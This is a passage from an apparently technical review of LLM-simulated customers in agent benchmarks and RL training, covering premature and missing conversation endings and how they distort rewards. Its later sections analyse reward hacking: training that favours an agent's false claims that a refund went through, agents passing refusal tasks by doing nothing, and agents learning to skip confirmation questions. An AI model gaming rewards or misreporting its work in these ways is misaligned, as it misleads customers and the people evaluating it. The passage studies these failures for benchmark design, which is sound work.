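All these prompts rest on the assumption that a language model will stop at the right time if it is told when to stop and given a way to do it. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the way prompted models end conversations to the way real people do.

Ivey and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and a chatbot, usually GPT-3.5. A simulator received a person's first message and the chatbot's reply. It had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would not have answered, typically by writing "no response". They tried nine open-weight models with 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations, which produced 828,000 responses.

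Depending on the model, the simulators continued the conversation 87.1% to 98.6% of the time. They ended it about equally often whether the real person had left or stayed, so the few endings they predicted were not much use. Human annotators given the same task predicted an ending more often when the person had left.

Ivey and colleagues summarise this with an F1 score, which combines how many of the predicted endings were right with how many of the real endings the simulator found. The models scored between 0.023 and 0.214 and the annotators 0.600. This looks like a big difference in skill, both among the models and between models and people, but the score depends heavily on how often a simulator says "stop". If a share q of people leave and a simulator ends a share p of conversations at random, its expected score is roughly

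F1 = 2pq / (p + q).

The models that ended conversations least and most often did so at rates of 1.4% and 12.9%. If half the people left (q = 0.5), random endings at those rates would score about 0.03 and 0.21. The models scored 0.02 and 0.21, so they did about as well as random guessing. A program that ended every conversation would score 0.67, higher than the annotators' 0.600, so the annotators' score is weak evidence that they judged better than the models. Stronger evidence is that the annotators predicted endings more often when people had really left.

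The annotators were twelve of the paper's authors, and this score is based on 863 of the conversations they annotated. They had probably read more of WildChat than most people, so they may have known better how its conversations go.

The results for individual prompts are stronger evidence that an instruction is not enough. The prompt whose messages most resembled people's writing has a clear instruction to write "[no response]" if there is no need to continue, and its F1 score for endings was 0.019. The prompt whose messages least resembled people's writing has no such instruction in its printed form, and it scored 0.022. This compares only two prompts, which differ in many other ways, but the instruction seems to have made very little difference.

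Asking the model to think about the person's goal may have helped more. When a prompt had the model first work out what the person wanted and whether the chatbot had provided it, the model produced endings in 13% of English conversations, 6% of Chinese ones and 16% of Russian ones. With a prompt that focused on overriding the model's usual style, it did so in 1%, 0.5% and 3%. Ivey and colleagues compared three prompts, translated by native speakers, on three models and 10,000 conversations in each language. Predictions of endings were still worse than chance in all three languages.

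Simulators that only had a prompt hardly ever ended conversations, whereas the simulator that Kong and colleagues describe, which was trained on people's last messages, tended to leave after a round or two. A stronger warning against leaving early would help with the trained simulator but make the prompted ones even less likely to leave. Later developers returned to training on real endings, with more attention to what had happened in the conversation.

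Ivey and colleagues' rates should not be applied to customer service, because their simulators had only one chance to end the conversation, after a single exchange. In many cases, the text probably didn't show why the person had left. Someone might have got a good answer, lost interest or had to catch a bus. Mei Davis's simulator has an easier task because its prompt states her goals. It also ran on GPT-4, which was not among the nine models. It may well have ended conversations at better moments, but only reading the transcripts could show whether it did.

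## What checks of the transcripts found, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, four groups of researchers checked conversations between agents and prompted simulators for the simulator's mistakes, either themselves or with another language model. They found customers who left on the word "yes", as Dana did. It is harder to say how often this happens, because each group counted something different and most counted endings together with other errors.

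### Leaving on a yes

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tested whether simulated customers make an agent fail in the same places as real ones do. They compared 483 conversations in which real people played the customer in τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks with runs of the same tasks by several simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then labeled the main cause of each failure, using the conversation, its instructions and its success criteria. A researcher reviewed three batches of 100 labels, adjusting the categories after each batch, and changed only one label in the last. One of the 16 causes on the final list is a simulated user leaving while the agent is behaving correctly and still needs a turn.

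In their example, a customer called Yusuf wants two changes to a pending order: a new shipping address, and the cheapest green Bluetooth speaker in place of the one he ordered. The agent checks his identity, describes both changes and asks him to reply YES to approve them. He says yes. The agent updates the address, tells him so, and asks whether it should also change the speaker. Yusuf answers "yes ###STOP###", which ends the episode before the agent can change the speaker, so the agent fails the task.

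Kantharuban and Mueller blame the simulated user, and the stop is clearly wrong. But Yusuf had apparently approved both changes with his first yes, so another of their 16 causes seems to fit too. It covers an agent that doesn't carry out an action the customer has authorised, even if the authorisation came earlier in the conversation. If the agent had made both changes after the first yes, it would not have asked the second question, and Yusuf could not have ended the conversation there.

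The agent did start with the right change. In another conversation about the same order, it changed the speaker first and could then no longer change the address. In this conversation, the agent may also have asked again because the shop's rules require it to list the details of every change before making it. The label gives only one main cause for each failure, so it doesn't show that the agent may have contributed.

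Kantharuban and Mueller report the share of labelled failures that they attribute to the user, but not how often customers left too early. That share includes premature stops, simulators that fall out of character, and smaller slips such as asking for the wrong number of bags, so it can only give a rough upper limit for premature stops. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer with no added persona, about 30% of episodes failed, and the user was responsible for 29% of the labelled failures. At most, then, roughly 9% of all episodes failed because of premature stops. The same calculation for the real people gives about 8%.

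The simulated user's share of failures can change greatly with the prompt, even when the model stays the same. Kantharuban and Mueller had Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replay the human sessions with different prompts. The simulated user was responsible for 9% of labelled failures without a persona, 16% with a persona from their own method, and 83% with one from RealUserSim, which adds a persona extracted from real conversations to the simulator's instructions. They don't say how many of the extra errors were early exits.

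One conversation with a RealUserSim persona also shows why early exits are hard to count. The customer gives an order number that doesn't exist, and the agent asks her to check it. She replies that it is the only one she has and adds the stop string. Her first mistake was the order number, but her leaving also kept the agent from looking for the order another way. Someone who has to choose one main cause could reasonably choose either.

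### Thirteen early endings in 200 conversations

Barres and colleagues counted premature endings separately in an appendix to the τ²-bench paper. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent in 200 conversations, and two people reviewed each one. The reviewers checked whether the simulated customer followed the general guidelines and its own instructions, used its tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

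| Domain | Conversations | Simulator errors | Critical errors | Premature endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) | 2 (2%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) | 8 (16%) |

The percentages in the last column assume at most one such error per conversation. According to the original table's caption, telecom had no critical errors, but the table itself and the text both give three in 50. The appendix includes one of them, so three is almost certainly correct.

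The telecom simulator made by far the fewest errors, which Barres and colleagues attribute to the phone tools that constrain what the customer can do and report. But all eight of its errors were premature endings, which gave it the highest rate of that error. In the printed example, the agent offers to transfer the customer to a human, and the customer accepts and adds ###TRANSFER### before the agent has called the transfer tool. That token is meant for a transfer that has already happened. A phone tool that shows the customer his signal strength doesn't show whether the agent has called the transfer tool. Five of the eight premature endings did no harm, because the error is critical only if it prevents a transfer that the task requires.

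All three retail endings came immediately after the customer's confirmation. In the printed one, the agent asks the customer to confirm that he has listed every item he wants to modify, because it can modify the order only once. He confirms, tells it to proceed, thanks it and ends the conversation, and the order is left unchanged. In both domains, the simulator seems to treat agreement as the end of the task. This fault is narrower than generally bad timing, and developers can look for it by checking whether the stop string appears in the same message as a "yes".

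The airline count of two is probably too low. In one conversation that the annotators labeled "missing constraint", the customer should have asked for a human agent if his outbound flight was unavailable. Instead, in a single message, he asked the agent to search for flights in both directions, thanked it and ended the conversation before it could search. The published category covers his failure to ask for a human agent, but not the early ending.

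All three premature endings in retail are described as preventing the agent from completing the transaction. Counting these as critical, along with three in telecom and up to two in airline, gives six to eight critical premature endings in 200 conversations, or 3% to 4%. Premature endings would then account for half the critical errors in retail, all of them in telecom, and at most two of the 13 in airline. The samples are small, so three cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 16%.

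### Leaving things unsaid

A much higher figure, 19.5%, has a different denominator. It comes from a benchmark for agents that answer questions about hospital records. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash plays a user who knows no database language. The user begins with a vague question and gradually supplies the details. After each conversation, a second model, called the validator, checks whether the simulated user followed its instructions. If the validator finds a mistake, the software reruns the conversation.

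Premature endings made up 19.5% of the errors that led to these repeats. Lee and colleagues don't report how many conversations were repeated, so the share of all conversations with premature endings is unknown. If the validator rejected one in ten, premature endings would have affected about 2% of conversations, and if it rejected half, about 10%. These estimates would cover only the errors left after an earlier check, in which a separate model call reviews each of the user's messages before the agent sees it and asks for a revision if necessary.

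Lee and colleagues also define a premature ending differently, as one where the user sends the end signal before giving all the information in its instructions. This is more like Dana leaving before she mentions her new address than Dana leaving on a yes. The largest category of errors, at 41.8%, is very similar and covers users who end the conversation without stating particular conditions, such as how many results they want. Together, the two categories account for 61.3% of the errors, so in most rejected conversations the user left something unsaid.

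The "yes" mistake should be rarer here because the prompt requires the simulated user to send the end signal in a message of its own. A simulated user that follows this rule can't end the conversation until it gets a reply to its "yes".

The validator is not fully reliable either. Lee and colleagues read 100 conversations and found that it had wrongly rejected 10 and missed deviations in 9. Seven of the missed deviations were behavioural, such as leaving without asking the agent to double-check its answer. The 19.5% may therefore include some users who left at a reasonable point, and the validator missed some who left too early.

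### Why the customer believes the agent

A reader can spot a stop string attached to a "yes" more easily than a false success, where the customer's goodbye may look exactly like the one in a successful conversation. Recognising a false success often requires comparing what the agent said with what it did, which the simulated customer can't do.

This is partly deliberate. Lee and colleagues keep the simulated user away from the database and the correct answer because it might otherwise give the agent hints. They tell the user that it doesn't know whether an answer is correct. If an answer "seems satisfactory", the user must ask the agent to check that it covers every goal, and may leave if it does. This check could catch a part of the request that the agent has forgotten, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong number, since the agent that produced the number is also the one checking it.

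The agents in this benchmark often gave wrong answers that a user couldn't recognize as wrong. Lee and colleagues examined tasks that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the agents they tested, failed in all five attempts. In 51.9% of these failures, the agent hadn't found all the relevant terms in the database. For example, it might search for patients on warfarin and overlook those whose records give the brand name, Coumadin. It would then report too few patients, and the user would have no reason to doubt the number.

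A user who can't check the database may also give up too soon. In one task about a patient with epilepsy, the user asks when the patient was prescribed carbamazepine. If there is no such prescription, the user is told to ask about other epilepsy drugs, and to end the conversation if there are none of those either. A matching prescription does exist, but if the agent searches badly and reports that it found nothing, the instructions require the user to leave. The agent deserves to fail for the bad search, although a user who doubted the report might have given it another chance.

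Giving the customer a way to check doesn't always prevent false reports. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) prints part of a telecom conversation in which a customer with tools for checking the phone is trying to send a picture. The last relevant check reported a failure. The customer tries again and says that it worked and that the phone shows the picture as sent, although no tool has reported this. An agent that believes the customer will probably close the case.

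Real customers also accept wrong results. In one retail task in Kantharuban and Mueller's study, the customer has to exchange a pair of earbuds for the cheapest suitable pair elsewhere in the same order. That pair costs $232.49, but the shop's catalogue has a suitable pair outside the order for $226.49. The real person asked for the cheapest option without restating that it had to come from the order, and approved the $226.49 pair. The agent made the exchange and scored 0.

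They then gave GPT-5.4 Mini a persona based on this person's conversation. The simulator stated the restriction correctly, and the agent listed both pairs with their prices. The simulator still chose the pair from the catalogue, waited for the exchange, said thanks and stopped. It could have noticed the mistake from the agent's message alone, without seeing the database. This is one selected conversation, and the same persona led to success in two other runs, but it suggests that a realistic simulator should sometimes end a conversation satisfied with the wrong product, as people do.

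None of the four studies gives a separate count of false successes. Barres and colleagues' annotators looked for departures from the simulator's instructions and for unnatural replies. A simulated customer who believes the agent's false claim and thanks it may be following the instructions, so a low error rate for the simulator doesn't mean false successes are rare.

### One agent and seven simulated users

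Jain and Sandhu measured how much an agent's score depends on which model plays the customer. They used GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models take turns as the customer in 375 retail, airline, telecom and banking tasks. The table gives averages across the four domains.

| Simulated user | Agent's task success | Conversations in which the user passed its own check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 |
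| Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .612 |
| Gemma-31B | .737 | .845 |
| Gemma-26B | .720 | .759 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | .720 | .752 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | .644 | .599 |

The agent's success rate is 15.2 percentage points higher in the best row than in the worst. Each simulator attempted each task only once, so each average has a standard error of about two points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

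The last column shows how often the simulated customer followed its instructions. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria based on the customer's private instructions and the general rules for simulators. It had to quote the passage that supported each criterion, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without being told which model had played the customer. A conversation passes only if the customer meets every criterion that applies.

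This test is strict because a customer must meet every criterion to pass. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a customer who met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 75% of conversations (0.95^5.7 ≈ 0.75).

The customer failed this check in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. The most common failure, which Jain and Sandhu counted 480 times, was volunteering information before the agent asked for it, as when a customer opens the conversation with his name and phone number. The 24.4% therefore doesn't measure how often conversations ended wrongly. It also excludes conversations like Yusuf's, in which a premature stop lost the agent its reward, because it covers only successful ones.

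The paper classes most wrong endings as goal deviation, which includes stopping too early, accepting a forbidden or insufficient outcome, and abandoning the goal. It counts 134 such failures in 2,618 graded conversations, so at most about 5% of conversations had one. It doesn't divide this number into premature stops and false successes. The customer who wrongly reported that the picture had been sent falls under a separate category, for claims without evidence.

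The agent's success rate was 51.5 percentage points lower on average when the customer deviated from the goal, but only 4.3 points lower when the customer gave information too soon. Some of the larger drop probably reflects the agent's own mistakes. Goal deviations include accepting an insufficient outcome, which a customer can do only if the agent provides one, and an agent that does so is probably already failing. They also include stopping too early, which a customer can do without any mistake by the agent. Because the category combines the two, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop the customer caused.

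Even if the customer's goal deviations caused the whole drop in success, they would explain only a small part of the failures. Applying the average drop to 134 conversations gives about 69 lost successes, or 2.6% of all conversations. That is too few to explain the 15-point gap between the best and worst simulators, unless most of the deviations came from one or two of them. GPT-5.4 Mini might be one, since the agent's success rate with it was .588 in retail and .640 in airline, but .895 in telecom. Those rates would fit a customer who often leaves before the agent can change an order or a booking, but also one who gives the wrong details.

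The grading model also missed some errors. For telecom, Jain and Sandhu could check mechanically whether the customer had made the required changes on the phone. At least one change was missing in 54 of the 658 conversations they could check, yet 23 of those 54 customers had passed every criterion. A customer can miss a change by leaving too soon as well as by ignoring the agent's request, so some of these cases may be wrong endings. One person did Jain and Sandhu's own review of the method, which covered only ten tasks and 50 further criteria or judgements.

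### Conversations that go on too long

There is much less evidence about non-termination, partly because researchers often start from failed episodes, and an agent stuck exchanging goodbyes may already have completed the task and passed. Neither Kantharuban and Mueller's 16 causes nor the error types that Barres and colleagues report include repeated courtesies after a finished task, and neither group reports how often they occur.

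Kantharuban and Mueller use the label "environment error" both for faults in the test software and for conversations that reach their turn limit when no clearer cause is visible. In their example, an airline customer wants to spend less than $1,000, but the upgrade to business class would add $2,010. The agent suggests cheaper options, and the customer asks what one after another would cost in business class until the conversation reaches the limit. The customer's problem is still unresolved, so this is not quite non-termination, but it shows that a conversation can reach its limit while both sides behave fairly sensibly.

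Kantharuban and Mueller don't give a rate for these errors, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The agent succeeded in 61% of the conversations with real people, or 75% when they left out failures caused by the user or the environment. The agent must have caused failures in about 0.61/0.75 − 0.61 = 20% of conversations. Another 8% or so failed because of the user. That leaves about 10% for environment errors and any failures without a usable label, so turn limits can't explain failures in much more than 10% of conversations. For GPT-5.4 Mini without a persona, the same calculation leaves about 5%.

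Some other conversations that repeat themselves count as agent errors. In one, a customer gives his first name, postcode and user ID, noah_ito_3850. The agent keeps asking for his last name, although it appears in the ID. The customer could have ended the repetition by typing "Ito", but Kantharuban and Mueller blame the agent.

The paper's category for unnecessary transfers includes agents that call the transfer tool repeatedly and leave the customer stuck, but the printed example has only one transfer. In it, a customer wants a price difference refunded to a gift card, and the agent correctly explains that it can no longer change the refund. When he complains that this is unfair, the agent announces a transfer to a human, which can prompt the simulator to leave. The paper gives no rate for repeated transfers.

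Firm rules meant to prevent endless conversations can also cause early exits if the simulator misapplies them. In a note to their figure for premature endings, Lee and colleagues say that they put rules for ending the conversation in the simulated user's instructions so that open-ended questions wouldn't lead it too far off course. The simulated user may also leave if the agent keeps failing and shows no sign of progress, and the software stops the agent after 30 actions.

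The number of exchanges alone is a poor sign of non-termination, because an agent that is struggling may ask more questions. For o4-mini, Lee and colleagues found that attempts with more exchanges tended to succeed less often, even among attempts at the same task.

### From tests to training

All these counts come from tests of finished agents. An agent changes during training, which can change how often the simulator leaves too early. Each question gives the simulator another chance to do so, and Yusuf left on the second of two. If a simulator wrongly adds the stop string to 3% of its confirmations, an agent that asks for confirmation once per task would lose 3% of its episodes this way, while one that asks twice could lose nearly 6%. An inexperienced agent that asks unnecessary questions might therefore face more premature stops than the models in these tests. The rate would then fall as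 the agent learned to ask less, even if the simulator stayed the same.

Kantharuban and Mueller looked for causes only in failed episodes. When episodes are used for training rather than testing, successful ones need checking too, because undeserved rewards also matter. Jain and Sandhu examined both and found that when customers gave information too soon, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average and still received full marks. Something similar could happen if a customer left as soon as the order had changed, since the agent would never have to report what it had done and a check of the database wouldn't reveal the difference.

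Jain and Sandhu did not measure what an agent would learn from this. They suggest a small experiment comparing the policies of agents trained with more faithful and less faithful simulators. To isolate the effect of endings, the simulators would have to differ only in when they end the conversation.

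## How an ending changes the reward an agent learns from

Even without that experiment, we can infer a lot from the training procedure about what a wrong ending would teach the agent. The agent learns from the score that follows the stop signal, so a wrong ending changes what the agent learns if it raises or lowers the score of some habits more than others.

### A training loop with a simulated customer

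In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the 165 tasks of the original τ-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They first had three Qwen3 models of different sizes imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations, to teach them to call tools and talk to a customer, and then trained them with reinforcement learning.

The agent attempts each task eight times, talking to the simulator and calling tools until the simulator writes ###STOP### or the conversation reaches 30 turns. The reward is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. Zhao and colleagues went through the 165 tasks 25 times, for a total of 165 × 8 × 25 = 33,000 conversations.

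The training program updates the model only on the agent's own messages and tool calls, not on the customer's messages or the tools' results. The agent therefore doesn't learn to write stop strings, and a premature stop can affect it only through the reward.

Zhao and colleagues also dropped τ-bench's check that the agent's messages contain the figures the customer needs, because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. Without it, an agent that registers Mei Davis's return would score 1 even if she left before hearing how much she could save. Some premature stops then no longer affect the reward, but the agent also has no incentive to tell her the amounts.

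### One group of eight scores

Zhao and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a form of the training method that compares each episode with its group's average:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is the attempt's reward and A is its advantage. The size of A determines how much more likely training makes the agent to repeat the attempt's messages and tool calls, or how much less likely if A is negative.

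Suppose the agent attempts Dana's refund eight times and succeeds in six. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. Plain GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a turn that asks for a missing date therefore gets the same credit as one that repeats a failed search within the same attempt.

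Now suppose the agent asked "Shall I go ahead?" in all eight attempts, and both failures were premature stops on Dana's "yes". The question gets six pushes up of 0.58 and two pushes down of 1.73, which cancel out. A habit that appears in every attempt therefore isn't penalised overall, even if it causes all the failures. Training can only discourage the question if the agent sometimes leaves it out. If the early imitation stage has made the agent ask almost every time, the habit has some protection from later training.

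Premature stops still add noise. If a perfect agent succeeds in all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and the agent rightly learns nothing from the group. If one of the eight ends prematurely, the seven successes get +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a rare failure. With premature stops in 5% of episodes, about a third of a perfect agent's groups would contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). Training on those groups would make the agent less likely to repeat whatever wording it happened to use before the customer left.

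How much reward an agent loses when a conversation ends early also depends on when it receives its points. In most of their exercises, Qian and colleagues award points turn by turn, and fixed rules determine whether the task is complete, not the simulated user's opinion. If the conversation ends after an agent has found three of four equally valuable details, it keeps three quarters of the points, whereas it would get nothing under a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end.

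*CollabLLM* (2025) estimates the long-term value of a reply by simulating conversations that could follow it. A simulator that leaves too early would make a clarifying question look useless, because the benefit comes later. Simulating more continuations would average out chance exits but wouldn't correct a simulator that consistently leaves on "yes".

### When premature stops bias learning

The clearest danger is that training will discourage habits that give the simulator an extra chance to leave, such as asking for confirmation. In an invented example, an agent that asks for confirmation would complete 70% of its tasks if the simulator never left early. An agent that acts without asking would complete 62%, because it sometimes changes the wrong thing.

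| | No premature stops | Premature stops in 10% of all episodes | Premature stops in 15% of episodes where the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first | 70% | 63% | 59.5% |
| Acts at once | 62% | 55.8% | 62% |

In the middle column, premature stops multiply both success rates by 0.9. Asking still succeeds more often, so enough training should teach the agent to ask. But the gap shrinks from 8 points to 7.2 and the scores become slightly noisier, so the training program would need about a third more conversations to detect the difference with the same confidence.

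In the last column, asking succeeds in 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of episodes and not asking succeeds in 62%, so training favours not asking. As the agent stopped asking, the training curve would show success rising from 59.5% to 62%, while its success with customers who stay would fall from 70% to 62%.

More generally, let p_ask and p_act be the two success rates without premature stops, and s the share of premature stops among episodes where the agent asks. Training penalises asking when

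s > 1 − p_act / p_ask.

With these numbers, the threshold is 11.4%. The rate in the τ²-bench review was lower, with three of 50 retail customers (6%) leaving right after confirming. At that rate, asking would still succeed in 65.8% of episodes and remain the better choice. But if acting at once succeeded in 67% of episodes instead of 62%, asking would be the worse choice at the same 6% rate.

Small advantages like this may be common, because a confirmation affects the reward only if it changes the result. If the agent was going to return the right kettle anyway, asking Dana first adds nothing to the score, and any premature stop makes asking score lower. The shop's rule helps real customers in ways the end-state check doesn't measure.

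In one experiment by Bao and colleagues, asking more questions barely changed an agent's success rate. They replaced random sentences in the simulated customer's replies with "[inaudible]" and told the agent that replies might be incomplete. The agent then asked questions about five times as often after a garbled reply, but success changed by only +1.9 points for an untrained agent and −1.2 points for a trained one. The questions concerned missing details, and the scores already include any harm from early exits. Still, if an agent gained two points by asking and would otherwise succeed 70% of the time, a premature-stop rate of 3% would cancel the gain.

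Asking can also help much more. Zhao and colleagues describe a customer who wants to swap the white earbuds in his order for blue ones at no extra cost. Before training, the agent immediately changes the order to a pair costing $226.49. The customer then asks for a pair without water resistance, but an order can be modified only once. After training, the agent lists three blue pairs, and the customer chooses one for $242.92. The agent tells him he will get $13.75 back and asks for a "yes". The agent failed every attempt at this task before training and succeeded in every attempt afterwards.

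In that conversation, the customer says yes, thanks the agent and stays until it has changed the order. If he had added the stop string to his thanks, as the customers in several transcripts did, the careful agent would have scored 0. This is one selected task, so it doesn't show how often the agent asks or how often the simulator stops early. But it shows that premature stops don't always outweigh the benefits of asking.

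The middle column of the table is also less realistic than it looks, because every extra question gives the simulator another opportunity to end the conversation. The effect would be neutral only if the chance of a premature stop over a whole conversation were the same however the agent behaved.

### Rewards for speed

Some training schemes favour short conversations even when the simulator stops at the right time. If each turn carries a penalty, as in the rule-based systems, an agent should give up when its expected gain from continuing is smaller than the total penalty for the remaining turns.

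*Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021) uses a small penalty of this kind to discourage long conversations. It also trains the simulated user together with the agent, with a shared reward, so training also pushes the simulator to end conversations quickly. This should do little harm if the reward for success is much larger than the penalty for a few extra turns, but when a task is likely to fail, stopping early improves the reward for both.

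Qian and colleagues' most successful scoring method discounts later rewards, although they didn't penalize turns directly. A reward r at turn j adds γ^(j−1) × r to the agent's total, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.73 at the fourth turn and 0.39 at the tenth. Across eight exercises, the larger of their two models averaged 0.565 with the discount and 0.508 without it, and the smaller averaged 0.527 with it and 0.466 without.

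The result was less clear for the customer-service tasks adapted from τ-bench. With the discount, the larger model completed 18.2% of tasks, down from 21.2%, and the smaller one completed 20.0%, up from 13.3%. With 165 test tasks, either difference could be due to chance.

Under a discount, unlike a turn charge, the agent gains nothing by giving up on a hopeless conversation, because a failure is worth 0 whether it comes at the third turn or the fifteenth. The agent does gain by succeeding sooner, which can be enough to discourage it from asking for confirmation. If asking adds one turn in the invented example, it is better only when 0.70γ > 0.62, which requires γ above about 0.89. With γ = 0.95, asking is still better, but the rate of premature stops above which it becomes worse falls from 11.4% to 6.8%. A mild preference for speed and an occasional premature stop could therefore together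 discourage asking when neither would do so alone.

Bao and colleagues use γ = 0.95 in a method that assigns credit to individual turns. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what information is missing and what its recent tool calls returned. The training program finds turns from different attempts where these notes match on a few points, such as the pending action and the details already known. It then compares what followed each turn and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage.

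Comparing attempts that start from the same situation makes it easier to tell a useful question from a useless search. If the simulator ends the conversation when it says "yes", the comparison could also increase the bias against asking for confirmation. Some attempts would ask and others would act at once, so the comparison would assign more of the blame to the question. More precise credit helps only if the simulator behaves much as customers do.

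### Rewards for a satisfied customer

A reward based on Dana's satisfaction could give an agent full reward for falsely claiming that her refund is on its way. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 70% of the time and satisfies Dana only when it succeeds, while a false claim of success convinces and satisfies her 90% of the time. The average reward is then 0.9 for the false claim and 0.7 for the honest attempt, so training favours the false claim. If designers combine her satisfaction with the end-state check, the false claim still gets the higher average reward when satisfaction makes up more than about 78% of the total. These figures are invented too, but the same incentive would exist whenever the agent can convince customers more often than it can help them.

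Simulated customers seem easy to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. When the agent made a mistake, the simulators tended to change their approach quietly, while people objected. The simulators also rated the interactions more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

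A simulator that raises every score in a group by the same amount would not mislead GRPO, because the advantages stay the same. But if it overrates bad conversations more than good ones, it shrinks the difference between their scores. For example, people might give a good conversation 0.9 and a bad one 0.3, while the simulator gives them 0.95 and 0.85. Random variation in the ratings could then affect training more than whether the agent did its job.

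Replacing the customer's opinion with an end-state check doesn't fully solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues found that τ-bench's binary reward has little relation to how people judge an interaction's quality. The reward is also the same for a completed request and a correct refusal, which makes a shortcut possible.

### Tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing

When the correct final database is the same as the initial one, as it was for the gift-card customer, premature stops raise the score. Suppose an airline customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that wrongly changes the booking in 40% of these conversations would succeed in 60% if none ended early. If the simulator ended 15% of them before the agent could make any change, the agent would succeed in 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 66%.

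Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested the extreme case, an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6.0% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). A GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent gets the same result on a task every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%.

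A second agent, which printed all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra tasks it passed require no change to the database, only a simple piece of text, such as the number 4, which was bound to appear somewhere in the output. Zhao and colleagues removed the text check from their training reward, so an agent no longer had to print anything to pass these tasks. An agent that did nothing should therefore have earned a reward on at least 40% of their airline tasks.

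This makes Zhao and colleagues' test scores harder to interpret. On τ-bench's airline tasks, their smallest model scored 11.0% before any training and 29.5% after, still below the agent that does nothing. It could have made much of that gain by learning to leave bookings alone. The paper combines tasks that require a change and tasks that don't into one airline score, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from this and how much from better service.

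GRPO could make an agent too reluctant to act early in training. When a weak agent fails all eight attempts at a difficult rebooking, every score is 0 and it learns nothing from the group. On a task where it should refuse, some attempts will probably leave the database unchanged and score 1, so the agent learns to do less. Until it can complete a few rebookings, most of what it learns about airline customers could come from tasks where doing nothing scores 1.

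The training records show no sign that the agents simply learned to end conversations. The average number of turns rose at first and then levelled off at about 21 to 23, and the agents transferred customers to human staff less often as training went on. But these are averages across all the tasks, so conversations on some tasks could still have ended early.

The benchmark has since had several corrections. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. The listed faults are wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the airline's policy, unclear descriptions and dates in the past. The list does not count a task as faulty because an agent can pass it by doing nothing. Depending on which tasks were removed, the do-nothing agent could pass anywhere from none to 19 (73%) of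 the remaining 26.

In March 2026, the maintainers of τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues had introduced, released τ³-bench, a version with corrected tasks. They now mark the original τ-bench as outdated. Correcting the answer key doesn't necessarily close this loophole, because correctly refusing a forbidden refund still leaves the database unchanged.

These tasks are worth keeping because an agent needs to learn when to refuse. A better reward would also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it couldn't help. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the score of a trivial agent. Developers could also run one before training to find which tasks reward inaction.

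### Conversations that reach the cap

If a simulator never ends the conversation, the cap cuts it off, and the training program has to score the unfinished attempt, leave it out, or estimate how it would have ended. The last option comes from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. Four succeed, two fail and two reach the cap. One of the last two was slow but nearly finished, with a 90% chance of success if it had continued. The other kept asking the same question and had a 10% chance. The table shows the advantage each kind of attempt would get under GRPO.

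| Treatment of the two capped attempts | Successes | Failures | Slow attempt | Looping attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Leave them out | +0.71 | −1.41 | none | none |
| Use the estimated chance of success | +0.81 | −1.36 | +0.60 | −1.14 |

Scoring conversations that reach the turn cap as 0 discourages loops and careful work equally. If an order has eight items to check, the agent may learn to skip some to stay under the cap. This is desirable only if real customers would lose patience by the time the conversation reached the cap.

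Leaving out attempts that reach the cap avoids penalising slow work, but it also removes the penalty for looping. Training still makes ordinary failures less likely, so a struggling agent could drift towards conversations that reach the cap and go unscored. Long tasks also reach the cap more often, so the agent would learn mostly from short ones.

Estimating the remaining value gives the most sensible advantages in the table, but only because the invented example includes the right probabilities. In practice, the training program would need a good estimate of the value remaining in a half-finished conversation, and GRPO doesn't train a model to provide one. Zhao and colleagues list the absence of such a model as a benefit of GRPO because it makes training simpler.

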